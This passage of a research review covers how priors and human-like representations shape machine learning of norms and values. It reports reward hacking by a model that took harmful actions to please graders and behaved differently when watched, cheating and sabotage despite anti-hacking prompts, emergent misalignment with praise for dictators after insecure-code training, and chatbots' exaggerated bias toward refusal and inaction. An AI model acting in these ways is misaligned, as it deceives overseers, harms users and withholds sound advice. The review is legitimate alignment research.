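An earlier study of perception, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), found that matching people more closely is not always an improvement. In its theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a boot than a slipper?" The information in each answer depends on how often the student would have answered differently. The formula is the same as for preference comparisons in which people sometimes pick the worse option. A student that disagrees with the teacher 10 percent of the time needs about two answers for each useful bit, and one that disagrees 30 percent of the time needs more than eight. At 50 percent, the answers are useless. At 90 percent, the student again needs only about two, because it can assume the opposite of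 what the teacher's answer seems to mean. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at intermediate levels of disagreement.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models that matched people most closely learned best from few examples, and those that matched least did better than those in the middle. The same pattern held for robustness to photographs that fool most vision models. The five most human-like models got 60 percent of them right, the five nearest the average got 10 percent, and the five least human-like got 31 percent.

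This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for its explanation of why models with low alignment learn well. The theory puts the worst point at 50 percent disagreement, while the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average of the 491. Unusual models may also learn well for unrelated reasons. For example, the BEiT family of models had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Alignment predicted about 20 percent of the variation in learning from one example per category, and less for clothing and handwritten digits, which looked less like the pictures people had judged. But if the U-shape holds for norms, making a machine somewhat more human-like could make it worse at learning them.

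These results compare existing models, whereas Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They adjusted a large vision model to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, used it to label many more sets of pictures, and trained other models on those labels. A reward model extends a limited number of human judgments in much the same way.

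One of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed them closer to other animals. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the trained models matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people matched it 62 percent of the time.

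The training also helped on tasks that did not involve judging similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the models on ten sets of pictures with one labeled example per category, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on photographs that most models misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also did better when the test pictures showed different subtypes from those in training, such as other breeds of dog.

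The trained models also learned from a large, capable teacher model, so some of their gains may not come from having more human-like representations. Among the 491 models that Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied, those trained to imitate another model tended to be more human-like and better at learning from few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments vary between cultures and contain mistakes, so a perfect match with people may not be desirable.

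Researchers have disagreed in a similar way about whether preferring shape makes vision models robust. People recognize objects mainly by shape, while many models trained on photographs rely more on texture and may label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues trained models on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the object. The models came to rely more on shape and handled many kinds of distortion better. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They found no clear link between preferring shape and robustness, and concluded that the variety of styles had made the models robust and that the human-like preference for shape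 was a by-product.

### Training a network to start with a prior

A similarity matrix or a preference for shape affects which features a learner uses. A prior can also favor some kinds of rule over others. Researchers can write a prior directly into a Bayesian model, but a neural network has no obvious place for one. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to transfer a prior to a network by giving it practice at learning.

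The prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB." It gave higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. A program drew languages from this prior, and the network learned each one from a small sample. After each round, the training procedure adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn that language better from the new starting point. This procedure is called meta-learning.

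McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages it had not practiced. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian model to do equally well. Their network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

The gains were smaller when the network learned English from 8.5 million words that parents said to children. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The network with practice scored 19.67, and an ordinary one scored 19.75. With about 266,000 words and a much smaller network, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. The practice also helped with long chains of phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen," which resemble the repeating patterns in the formal languages. So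 a prior seems to help most when data is scarce and the task resembles what the prior was designed for.

Instilling the prior also took a lot of data, since the network practiced for 25,000 rounds. Adults may likewise need only one example of a new moral rule because they have already learned so many others.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths's network never acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data however long it trains. Practice gave the network a good starting point, but its later training rewarded only a close fit to the examples. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues let it continue, the network fit its examples better but predicted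 new strings worse.

Stopping early arguably acts as a prior, since the network can reach only solutions near its starting point. Well and colleagues respond that the mathematical result behind this idea covers a much simpler kind of model, and that the implied prior may not match the intended one.

They also object to the original test, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. Well and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As. It got a perfect score on the original test and correctly predicted where strings ended for up to 38 As, but failed on every longer string. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, which works at any length. With 100,000 training strings, the network's limit rose only to 45.

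The network still handled strings more than twice as long as any in its training data, so its starting weights were useful whether or not they count as a prior. But if a machine's values depended on its starting weights in this way, later training could weaken those values, and good results on common cases would not show that the machine had learned the intended rule.

These experiments dealt with language rather than values. McCoy and Griffiths say the method can use any prior that a program can draw samples from, so it could in principle start from one of the hand-built Bayesian models of moral rules.

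### Telling what people want from what they notice

A machine can also misjudge people's values by assuming they see a situation as it does. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines have to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had already tested part of this argument in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what people value from what they do.

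In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues use a formula from Viano and colleagues (2021) to show how much reward a machine could lose by ignoring such misunderstandings. The loss is at most

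γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the size of the largest reward, D measures how far the person's picture of what actions do differs from reality, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, the factor in front of R × D is 90. If γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. A small misunderstanding can therefore do great damage in a long task, though the formula gives the worst case rather than the usual one.

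They then simulated people walking through mazes in which some walls had gaps that a person might overlook. One simulated person preferred a pink goal but overlooked the gaps. Only one of three mazes had a route to pink that didn't use them, so she went to a yellow goal in the other two. A standard learner confidently concluded that she preferred yellow. A learner that also considered whether she had noticed the gaps inferred correctly that she preferred pink. When the person noticed the gaps, the two learners did about equally well, so a machine doesn't always need to model people's concepts to infer their values.

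Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 percent answered correctly, and at least 98 percent did in each of the other three. However, the instructions warned participants that people sometimes overlook the gaps, and the researchers built the same possibility into the better learner. This was a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features that a person might overlook.

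### Learning how generous a group is

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer values from the behavior of real people. They recruited 190 Americans who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a cooking game. Each player earned points by making onion soup next to another cook, who had to walk further for onions. Players could help by leaving onions on a shared counter, but this took time from their own cooking. They did not know that the other cook was a computer program.

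In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues trained one artificial agent on each group's behavior, using a total of 2,958 recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. The agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more, and the difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

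In a harder test, agents repeatedly decided whether to keep their money or give some to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players gave more often. But the researchers had connected the two games by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource," and had also chosen the features that the agents used in the cooking game. Much of the ability to generalize therefore came from the researchers' understanding of both games.

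It is also uncertain whether the agents learned a cultural value. The two groups did not differ significantly in the third round. In both groups combined, players who had received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first. Women made up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender also influenced how people played. Some players may have shared little because they hadn't noticed the shared counter, in which case an agent trained on their behavior would treat an oversight as selfishness, as Alice's observer did.

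Oliveira and colleagues did not have people play the donation game, so it isn't known whether Latino players would really give more. They cite research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a game about trust differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A group's generosity in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its generosity in another.

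## Experiments in which a few examples teach the wrong lesson

A strong prior lets a learner manage with few examples. But if the prior is wrong, the learner needs extra examples to overcome it, and it acts on the wrong rule until it gets them.

### What a mistaken prior costs

Suppose a household forbids shoes indoors but lets repairers keep their boots on. Its robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against such an exemption. Whenever a repairer walks in wearing boots and nobody objects, the odds shift toward the exemption by a factor of 2. The factor isn't larger because people sometimes let a real breach pass. After n visits, the odds in favor of the exemption are

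2^n / 1,000.

After ten visits the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, barely better than even. The robot needs 15 visits to be at least 95 percent sure. A robot that started with even odds would need five, and one that started at 1,000 to 1 in favor would already be that sure before the first repairer arrived.

The robot needs only ten extra observations, and 20 would overcome odds of a million to 1. But if a repairer comes once a month, the robot will spend most of a year telling repairers to take off their boots. If each visit favored the exemption by only 1.1 to 1, reaching even odds would take 73 visits instead of ten. Visits from ordinary guests don't help at all, because guests behave the same way whether or not repairers are exempt.

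Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so a prior of zero always stays zero. The learner that considered only rooms therefore could not learn the exemption from any number of visits.

### Goals that matched only in training

In 2022, Langosco et al. and Shah et al. described artificial agents that learned the wrong goal even though their training rewarded the right one, which they called goal misgeneralization. In the best-known case, recounted in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the end. When the coin appeared in random places instead, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" fit its training equally well, so its inductive bias determined which one it learned.

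A few revealing examples may not be enough to prevent this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a simulated mouse that scores between 0 and 1 for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 of 100 mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score can produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will usually miss it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can fail in this way whenever the share of revealing situations is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible score that training tolerates.

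The proposed remedy is to change the training data. A second program looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so it keeps moving the cheese away from the corner while the mouse ignores it. If the mouse ends up within 0.01 points of the best possible score on the mix of mazes this program picks, it will also be within 0.01 points of the best on any other mix of the mazes the program can choose from. In experiments, agents trained in roughly this way pursued the wrong goal less often, though some still did. The method requires developers to be able to create situations that expose the wrong goal, and to reward the right behavior in them.

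A more human-like bias would probably have prevented the mistake with the coin, since people already know that coins are worth collecting. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling* also describes a similar experiment in which a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and learned to choose by position. A more human-like bias might not have helped there, since a student might well have spotted the same shortcut.

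More recent experiments show a related problem in much more capable models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model took seriously harmful actions to get a high score, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. When there was no obvious grader or reward for misbehaving, it appeared aligned. Unlike the agent with the coin, this model received rewards for the wrong behavior during training, so the data favored the wrong goal. People also learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, so a human-like bias alone might have made little difference.

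### Bad code and bad advice

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

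*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each training set had 6,000 examples, and matching sets of good advice did not cause misalignment. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in models that learned by trial and error with rewards for wrong answers.

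*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared the effects of secure and insecure code on four models. The table shows how aligned the models' answers to eight open questions were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
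| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost points after training on secure code. For Qwen3, this loss was about a third as large as the loss after training on insecure code, so the security flaws did not cause all of the loss.

### How few examples cause or undo the effect

A few hundred examples of bad advice on one topic can make a model misaligned on others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A random 5 percent of the examples (295) produced a slightly higher rate. One percent (59 examples) had little effect in a single pass, but the most influential 1 percent, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, produced most of the full effect.

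Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each training example would push the model toward misaligned answers, then checked the estimates by retraining. Depending on which 5 percent they chose, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 percent. But removing the most influential fifth of the full dataset lowered the rate only from 45 to 40 percent. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a filter built for one model may work less well for another.

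Good examples seem to offset bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, but for code it took three quarters. When 5 percent were bad, they found no misalignment in their tests. That is 300 bad examples, about as many as Paulo and colleagues needed to cause misalignment with bad advice alone. The two teams used different models and tests, so this comparison is rough.

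Good examples can also undo the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behavior persisted even after 180 steps.

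How quickly models recover may depend on details that have nothing to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a model alternating sets of examples of bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to realign the model so thoroughly that further bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

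### Inferring a character from a few acts

The persona selection model is one explanation for why training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise dictators. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security flaws into code is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious.

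The arithmetic is the same as for the robot and the repairers. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely to give insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it. Ten examples would bring the odds to about even, and a few more would make malice much more likely. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant is just as likely to write it, so even 6,000 examples would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. This would explain why presenting the code as course material largely removed the effect. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, though, and the models in these experiments needed many more than ten examples.

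Developers can use the same idea to protect a model by rewriting training prompts to ask for the bad behavior. Anthropic reports that this can prevent emergent misalignment, although in some cases the protection weakened with more passes through the data. Instructions against bad behavior can make misalignment worse. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Cheating despite a strict ban is stronger evidence of a bad character than cheating that nobody forbade.

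Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before any misalignment showed up in tests. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four other models and links them to web texts about villains and domination.

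Nadaf's evidence is mixed. When he blocked a group of internal directions related to persona while a model trained on bad data, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was training on, so the block may have prevented learning more generally. He also fine-tuned models on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, so he did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found.

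Harmless facts can also lead a model to adopt a character. In an introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, whose team studies emergent misalignment, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a model trained on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favorite composer. The facts fit a notorious dictator, and the model began to identify as him. Someone checking each example for harmful content would have found nothing wrong.

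### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from similar cases. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal activity. After training, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, though many layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

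Li and colleagues trained models on the same content written either as advice or as code, and the code format caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. They also instructed models to play an evil character without any fine-tuning, and here distance from the training data did not predict how harmful the answers were. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona.

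Their results count against a complete switch to a bad character but are compatible with a partial one, in which a model could draw on that character mainly when a question resembles the situations in which training brought it out. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect without training. Examples in a prompt can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, and presenting harmful answers as demonstrations raised the rate of misalignment by about 30 percentage points.

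Other findings are harder to explain as the model adopting a single, consistent villain persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some misaligned models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. It chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. So much of the change came with ordinary fine-tuning, but insecure code made it considerably larger.

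Whether a more human-like bias would have helped depends on which explanation is right. If models infer a character from a few acts, as people do, then this human-like habit helped cause the problem. But people also know that most insecure code comes from carelessness, so a more human-like prior about motives might have limited the damage.

If similarity explains why misalignment spreads, human-like representations might have limited the spread in some cases, because people see little in common between a security flaw and praise for a dictator. People see more in common between bad medical advice and other dangerous advice, so the same representations might let that kind of misalignment spread further. The human-like similarities that helped learners apply ethical ratings to new actions would also help them apply bad lessons.

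### Advice to do nothing

Some mistaken moral judgments in language models are exaggerated versions of human ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models, all old by now, were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

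Thirteen of the dilemmas concerned moral choices, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the human participants and usually recommended inaction. The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than people, so making their advice more human-like would have made it more selfish.

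A second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose an employee asks, "Should I report my manager's fraud?" and later, "Should I keep quiet about my manager's fraud?" An adviser who prefers inaction says no to the first question and yes to the second. An adviser who says no to both has given opposite advice about the same choice. The human participants did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both of the models' biases again.

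Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' moral judgments. They argue that this undermines conclusions from earlier studies. Cheung and colleagues reduced this problem by testing different wordings of the same dilemma, which is how they found the bias toward "no".

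Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The version with only pretraining showed neither bias, while the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. Centaur, a third version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. So the biases probably came from the data used to make the chatbot, not from pretraining or fine-tuning in general. This evidence comes from a single family of models.

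This may be because the chatbot's training contained many refusals of harmful requests. Those examples would fit "say no to harmful requests" and, less exactly, "say no", much as the coin at the end of the level fit two goals. Raters may also have preferred cautious advice because people expect moral rules to forbid acts more than omissions.

Centaur's results suggest that training on people's choices can avoid both biases, which appear to have been caused by training on which chatbot answers people approve of. Raters who see one answer to one wording of a question can find "no" sensible each time, and would notice the contradiction only by comparing answers to both wordings.

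## Arguments from human moral learning to machine alignment

Nearly all children learn to follow most of the norms around them, although nobody gives them a complete list. Some researchers conclude that developers won't have to specify values in detail either. Others think that children rely on something machines lack, or that a machine could learn every human norm without caring about any of them.

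### Values from simple rewards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in a series of essays that *The heritability of human values*, a critique, dates to July through September 2022. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

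1. The brain learns nearly all its concepts from experience. The genome can't know where in the brain a concept such as "death" will end up, so it can't attach a value to it directly.
2. The genome can build a general learner that predicts what comes next, along with simple rewards, such as one for tasting sugar when hungry.
3. With ordinary experience, this is enough to produce people who care about particular things, including one another.
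4. AI training also combines prediction with reward.

They conclude that developers could give a machine good values by choosing its experiences and rewards well, without writing the values down. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner supports the first premise by pointing out how hard it is to scan a trained neural network and find its concept of a tree.

Suppose a baby grabs a pouch of juice and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led her to act, which were about the pouch, so she comes to want juice rather than the reward itself. What a learner comes to value therefore depends on what they were thinking about when they acted. A boy whose grandmother smiles when he takes off his shoes could come to care about the floor, his grandmother or being praised. A machine with different concepts might learn something different from the same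 reward.

Behavior genetics raises a problem for the first premise because, in twin studies, genes account for about half of the differences in people's personalities. Turner answers that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome doesn't encode any mathematics. Genes could affect how parts of the brain learn. This answers the objection, but it also suggests that modest changes to the learner can change its values, and a neural network differs from a brain far more than brains differ from each other.

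The rewards may not be very simple either. A commenter on the critique guesses that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. At 30 characters a line, 5,000 lines come to 150 kilobytes, about the size of the shortest programs that brought out a pretrained model's abilities in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests. But a short program can be hard to find. This one evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has yet written it down.

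In the comments on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reader quotes Pope's advice to developers, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", and replies that it assumes developers are trying to build an aligned AI. Even those who are trying can base rewards only on what they notice, so a model that cheats without detection still gets its reward. Turner thinks critics who make this objection need to explain why learning from rewards and other people's reactions so often gives people decent values, if such learning can't produce them.

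### The drive for approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions...* (2025) that people have an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Imagining the other person's reaction has a similar effect, so people take pride in following norms even when they are alone. Machines that learn from rewards will not have this drive unless programmers build it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Byrnes therefore expects that such machines, given ordinary rewards, would not turn out like children.

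If a developer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the shoe rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to want to be seen following it. The robot would have no reason to follow the rule when she is out, because its reward depends only on what she sees. A boy alone in the house can still feel ashamed of his boots when he pictures his grandmother's face, because in Byrnes's account his reward responds to his own thoughts.

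The drive is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes it to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and calls his account of the circuit a sketch. The hypothesis fits the finding that five-year-olds enforce rules they made up alone, but so does Heyes's theory about familiarity and rewards for copying. The two explanations may be similar, since much of the reward that adults give for copying is approval.

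*Social drives 2* (2025) traces norm enforcement to ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth pushes for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and wants to punish her. This can only be part of the explanation, because three-year-olds protested when a puppet played a game the wrong way, even though the mistake didn't harm them.

If Byrnes is right, corrections are a small part of the data that children learn norms from. He guesses that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day. Even at 2,000 times a day, it would fire 730,000 times a year, about 19 times the number of corrections estimated from Dahl's home visits. Children would then need few examples of each norm only because they receive so many signals about what other people think of them.

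Byrnes agrees that language models act to some extent as if they wanted approval, and attributes this to their imitating people who do. This complicates the argument, because it means a machine can pick up at least the behavior from text, without anyone programming the drive. Pessimists expect the imitation to break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.

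Anthropic's model that learned to cheat gives the pessimists some support, because it behaved differently when there was an obvious grader to satisfy. But its developers had deliberately rewarded cheating, so the experiment shows only that training can override the imitation, not that it usually will.

### What losing one value could cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argues more pessimistically in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many parts, and that losing a single one could make the future worthless. He thinks these parts came from the particular history of human evolution and will not appear in just any intelligent mind. He concludes that a good future requires a "goal system with detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality. In his best-known example, a mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find the best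 possible experience and repeat it until the end of time.

In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky specifies that his claim is about an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. The claim concerns how much information the finished system must contain and leaves open where that information comes from, so it doesn't by itself show that alignment needs an enormous amount of data. Much of the information could come from pretraining. For example, a great many stories take it for granted that a life shouldn't consist of one repeated experience, even if people seldom write this explicitly.

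Children may get their values in a similar way. Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, proposes that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, without needing rewards, and that simple rewards then connect these concepts to behavior. Millidge warns that many of the details of this proposal are almost certainly wrong.

If pretraining supplies the concepts, the alignment data only has to pick out the right one. Suppose a model has 2^20 concepts, a little over a million, and one of them is "what this family would approve of". Picking it out takes 20 bits, however long a full description of the family's views would be. If each preference comparison provided one full bit, 20 comparisons would be enough.

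However, some of the other concepts will be very similar to the intended one, such as "what looks fine to the person checking". If the two give different verdicts in one case out of 1,000, developers need about 3,000 random comparisons for a 95 percent chance of including one that separates them. If the person checking also labels the comparisons, no number will be enough. So pretraining can greatly reduce the alignment data needed, but it doesn't ensure that training will select the intended concept over a close substitute.

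Others question whether values are so fragile. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe...* describes Pope's view that human values are bargains among many simple circuits in the brain, and that the result doesn't depend much on the exact strength of each. The comment imagines a version of the reader who grew up fond of scuttling spiders instead of small fluffy animals, and suggests that the two would mostly get along. But this example only changes what someone is fond of, while Yudkowsky's example of a mind that never gets bored removes a value entirely, leaving no circuit to bargain for novelty.

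Yudkowsky's argument, taken literally, would also rule out a future shaped by any single person, since no two people share every value. The danger he describes depends on how much power an agent has and how single-mindedly it pursues its goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but finds it less troubling than Yudkowsky does, especially for AI systems of intermediate ability. Developers don't have to build systems with long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the extreme. For example, a household robot that follows instructions would do little harm even if it never got bored.

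### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that alignment is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought. According to Barnett, they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and also hard to get an AI to care about what that function values. He argues that language models have made the first task easier, since GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably and anyone could ask it to. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it judges to be good.

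His premise about GPT-4's judgment holds up well for everyday norms, though less well for differences between societies. A machine that used such a model to choose among a huge number of actions would also tend to pick ones the model overrates, as happened when researchers used reward models to pick the best of thousands of answers. An ordinary person's judgment may therefore be good enough for giving advice but not for choosing what a powerful machine should do.

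Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was making it want those things, and that the complexity of human values made this harder. In the essay's notes, Barnett quotes MIRI's example of people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but do not give up contraception as a result. They understand the goal of the process that made them without adopting it.

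Preferences could be harder to get right than beliefs, because a wrong preference may never cause a mistake during training. A model that believes mud doesn't stain carpets will make some wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a model that only wants to look considerate may behave perfectly throughout training. Children can also know a norm without following it, as the youngest ones in the sticker-sharing experiment did. Similarly, in emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code began recommending crimes, though they presumably still knew that people disapprove of crime.

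Critics of Barnett also compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger. A machine could always have done that, they argued, but having a reliable source of moral advice doesn't give it the goal of following the advice. Others in the discussion answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decisions. This is an advantage, but the rest of the system still has to act on the model's judgments.

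In the same discussion, Turner asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The fact that a model was trained to predict text doesn't show what process inside it produces the predictions. He also argued that if developers can reliably steer what a model does, that is evidence that they can control its motivations. His argument weakens confident claims that models don't care, but it doesn't show that they do.

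Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, accepts that current models care about people's preferences and asks the more testable question of whether powerful models would do so robustly. They would have to avoid also caring about other things, generalize correctly, and keep behaving well when pursuing their goals much harder and for much longer. He would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

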